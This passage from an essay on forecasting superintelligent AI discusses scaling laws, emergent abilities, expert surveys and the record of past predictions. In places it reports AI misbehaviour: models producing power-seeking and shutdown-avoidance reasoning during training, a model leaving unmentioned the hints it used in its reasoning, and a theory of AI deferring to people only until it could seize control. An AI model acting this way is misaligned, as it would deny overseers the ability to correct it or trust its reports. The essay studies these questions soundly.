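| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

By the end of training, the model produced power-seeking reasoning less than half as often as at the start, although the results at step 200 would have suggested that rewarding success makes models seek power. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and three began to. If change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate for a larger model in the same family was also lower at the end, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% at the start.

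The wording of the prompts did not explain the rise and fall. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each task by whether it sounded harmful, served a social good or presented people as obstacles, and these features explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. The judging is a bigger weakness. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average but on only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The answers are also only text, and a model's written reasoning about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that it would try to.

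### Predictable error and surprising abilities

Forecasters would like to know in advance when a larger model will start to behave differently. One thing they can predict is its loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. Hägele and colleagues note that loss broadly follows a power law,

loss ∝ *N*^(−α),

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a fifth.

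Particular abilities have been harder to foresee. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above that level, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo suggested that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others.

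| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the number of correct digits would look like almost no ability followed by a sudden jump if a researcher counted only perfect answers.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' results on two multiple-choice exams during training. It used accuracy and two measures that give partial credit, and all three improved only after the loss had fallen below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that jumps also remain in some other tasks, including a kind of arithmetic and translation from French. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of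 Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that scores on multiple-choice tests may stay flat before a jump because results on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions and cancel out. Tracking the two groups separately could give some warning.

Even where the scoring method explains an unexpected jump in ability, the jump can still matter in practice. For example, a bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of measure depends partly on what counts as mastering a task.

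If each step of a 1,000-step plan succeeds 99% of the time and no one can repair a mistake, the plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. A modest gain in per-step reliability could therefore turn an agent that rarely finishes long plans into one that usually does. A forecaster who measured individual steps might predict this change, but would first have to know which steps the plan required.

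### Extending the trends to a much more capable system

Sohl-Dickstein argues that measured relationships between kinds of error will predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments will, because scaling laws for loss have often held from toy models up to capable ones. That is a good argument about loss, but the trends in goal-directedness have a much shorter record, and each is hard to extrapolate for its own reason.

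Mazeika and colleagues plotted coherence against scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Nobody can score above 100%, so a system far beyond human ability would sit at the same end of the graph as one that merely knew all the answers. The share of circular preferences had already fallen below 1%, so it could not fall much further. Hägele and colleagues could compare models only on tasks with a known right answer, and people might not know the right answers to the tasks that matter most to a superintelligence. METR's time horizons have a similar limit because testers run out of sufficiently long tasks.

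The rise and fall that Alparslan and colleagues found took place during the training of a single model of fixed size. A trend across model sizes could likewise reverse when developers change their methods. Commenters on the "Hot Mess" dispute point out that companies are deliberately training models to carry out long projects, so the steadiness of future systems depends partly on what customers will pay for. Even if larger models did not become more goal-directed on their own, developers could still train them to be.

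Present evidence best supports structural claims about behaviour within a single task. A capable agent with a job to finish has a reason to keep running and to get what the job requires, and some models have acted on that reason when their instructions were unclear. There is much less evidence that models carry goals of their own from one task to the next, and forecasts of long-term resource accumulation depend on such goals.

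A system also doesn't need perfect coherence to be powerful. One commenter describes an agent that is less coherent than its rival but so much more intelligent that it wins anyway. Human governments often work against themselves. One department may subsidise a crop while another pays farmers to grow less of it, yet governments still reshape the land other species live on. So even if a superintelligence had somewhat muddled goals, its effect on people could still be large.

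## Expert opinion and the record of past predictions

Experiments can only examine existing systems, so researchers have also asked specialists what they expect of later ones. AI Impacts has run the largest survey of this kind four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round included questions about predictability.

### What AI researchers expect to foresee

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so between 649 and 667 people judged each of eleven traits, estimating how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have it.

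The most widely expected trait was the ability to "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", which 82.3% of respondents called likely or very likely. A smaller majority, 69.1%, expected systems that would often behave in ways that surprised people. The median answer was an even chance that people could trust some systems to explain their actions accurately. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance.

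In a separate question, Grace and colleagues asked 912 respondents whether users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". They specified that this meant an AI that "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the choice was a good one. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives the full results.

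| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

The first result resembles Vingean uncertainty, since a system that finds an unexpected way to its goal still reaches the goal. But the question was only whether some systems would do this, and those systems need not be far beyond human ability. "Surprising" behaviour also includes stupid mistakes. So the answers don't show whether researchers think behaviour becomes harder to predict as intelligence rises.

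The survey answers are also old, given about a year before OpenAI released o1, its first model to write out long reasoning before answering. This reasoning looks like an explanation, but it can leave out what influenced the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into exam questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time when it used them.

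AI Impacts surveyed researchers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the analysis included 1,580 researchers, from about 19,900 invitations. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 10%, up from 5%. The article gives no results for the questions about surprise and true reasons, so it is unclear whether AI Impacts asked them again.

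Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. They also cite research by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Only 7.6% of the AI researchers surveyed had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, and 10.3% about the social effects.

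Researchers at the leading companies, who are probably underrepresented in the survey, don't agree with one another either. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow development. The estimates differ in their time limits and conditions, so averaging them would not give a meaningful forecast.

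### Forecasts of speed

Forecasters have often put dates on how fast machines would improve, and some of those dates have passed. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1993 Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and on the usual reading that forecast failed. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

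Other forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by about 2045. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models alongside a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If even a few of the results meet the standard of those journals, the survey's estimate was almost twenty years too late.

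More recent forecasts have been specific enough to check within a year. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and build superintelligence. In February 2026 the project compared the scenario with the events of 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of its other predictions to be on track. The project has also changed its dates. Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

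A group of forecasters did somewhat better in a separate survey about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track *AI 2027*'s view of the future. The same forecasters expected machines to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030, but their accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is only modest evidence for that date.

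The Forecasting Research Institute runs a long-term panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some of its questions have no factual answer to check, so it asks panellists to predict one another's opinions instead. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to one such result. The institute had presented 23% as the probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say the state of AI in 2030 was closest to the rapid scenario. A forecaster can do well on such a question by knowing the other panellists, without knowing much about AI.

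### Forecasts of behaviour

Someone can be wrong about when a machine will arrive and right about what it will do. Good was wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, but that has no bearing on whether it would design better machines. He also treated control as a condition rather than a forecast, since he thought the machine would be the last invention people needed only if it stayed under control.

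In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people would be able to talk to aliens, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He reasoned that every intelligence has limited time, space and materials, so it needs efficient ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that certain ideas, such as arithmetic, are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving intelligence would eventually find them.

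He supported this with an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow had worked through a few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Some stopped at once, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all added one symbol to a string again and again, a primitive form of counting. A mind that searched through simple processes would therefore probably come across counting early.

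Later evidence gives Minsky some support. The Babylonians and the Maya independently invented ways of writing numbers in which a digit's position determines its value, but this is limited evidence because they had the same kind of brain. The human chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero's network are better evidence. Even so, machines can solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It treated the numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometry, rather than adding them and subtracting 113 when necessary.

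Minsky limited his claim to minds that still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He thought people might not sympathise with what minds past that stage considered important. A superintelligence that had secured its survival might be past that stage.

Omohundro's prediction about drives is easier to test on machines. Experiments on current models, including the shutdown tests, have given mixed results, and none of those models was far above human ability.

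| Forecast | Subject | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Speed | Failed |
| Vinge: the means for superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Speed | Failed on the usual reading |
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress during 2025 | Speed | Too fast |
| 2023 survey: publishable theorems by about 2045 | Speed | Probably much too slow |
| 2023 survey: some systems find unexpected ways to reach goals by 2043 | Behaviour | Came true early, for example in the attack on Hugging Face |
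| Minsky: every intelligence finds ideas such as arithmetic | Behaviour | Some support, but no test on a mind far beyond ours |
| Omohundro: advanced systems protect themselves and seek resources | Behaviour | Mixed evidence from current models, and no test far above human ability |
| Bostrom: a superintelligence spreads through space at great speed | Behaviour | No direct test possible until one exists |

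### How far a good record reaches

A rule can fit a long record and then fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. On their curve, population grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (*t*\* − *t*),

where *t* is the present date and *t*\* is the date on which population would become infinite. They calculated that this would be Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula implies that population doubles each time the remaining period halves. Starting from about 3 billion in 1960, with 67 years left, it gives 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The real figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion. The curve was still fairly accurate after 33 years and badly wrong after 50, because people began having fewer children.

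Forecasts of how a superintelligence will behave have a further problem, which is that competing theories may predict exactly the same thing about weaker systems. Suppose one theory is that AI systems leave people in charge however capable they become, and another is that they do so only until they could win a contest for control. After a test, the odds between the theories become

new odds = old odds × P(result | first theory) / P(result | second theory).

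If a system is too weak to win and knows it, both theories predict that it will leave people in charge. The fraction is then 1, so even a thousand successful tests do not change the odds.

The tests would reveal more if weak systems sometimes misjudged their chances. If the second theory predicted an attempt to seize control in 1% of tests, 500 tests without an attempt would favour the first theory by about 150 to one. But a more capable system should misjudge its chances less often, which would weaken this evidence. Safe behaviour in a system that could plausibly have seized control would be better evidence, though testing for it would be dangerous.

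Forecasters have little relevant track record. Someone who correctly predicted 2025 benchmark scores has shown some skill at extending trends in test results over one year. Predicting what a very different mind will want in twenty years is a separate skill, which nobody has had the chance to demonstrate.

### Degrees of predictability

Some untested claims about superintelligence are more doubtful than others. The claim that a superintelligence will turn the Moon into computers can't be more probable than the claim that it will use energy, because converting the Moon would use energy. Converting the Moon would also require the system to want more computation, find the Moon a good source of material and meet no effective resistance. If each of those three conditions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 51%.

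Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that some aspects of the future are more predictable than others. Like Nielsen, he counts it as prediction to rule out a scenario or to have grounds for thinking one scenario more likely than another. He places human knowledge of the future somewhere between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue.

Bostrom was answering Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had written that preparing for new technology doesn't require accurate prediction. They thought it required a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions. He replied that each of these relies on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and nobody can build a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand. His reply matters for superintelligence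 because a plan to watch the system and adapt will work only if the system leaves people the time and power to do so.

Bostrom also points out that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. If we know where a traveller is going, we may be able to predict that she will have arrived after five hours, even if we can't say where she will be after one. When a superintelligence's goals are unknown, the same reasoning supports only forecasts that hold for many possible goals. Bostrom suggests that cosmology may make the very distant future relatively easy to predict, but such forecasts can also depend on what agents do. Astronomers expect the Sun to become a red giant in about five billion years, but that could change if someone were able to remove some of its matter and chose to do so.

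Forecasters can also predict a superintelligence's capabilities more confidently than its choices. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if research never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false if some physically possible technologies are too difficult ever to develop. Even if it is true, it doesn't establish whether or how anyone will use those capabilities. Engineers can study machines that they can't yet build by calculating from established physics, a method that Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, called theoretical applied science. A forecaster using this method can be fairly confident that a superintelligence could take an asteroid apart, but can't tell from the calculation whether it would want to.
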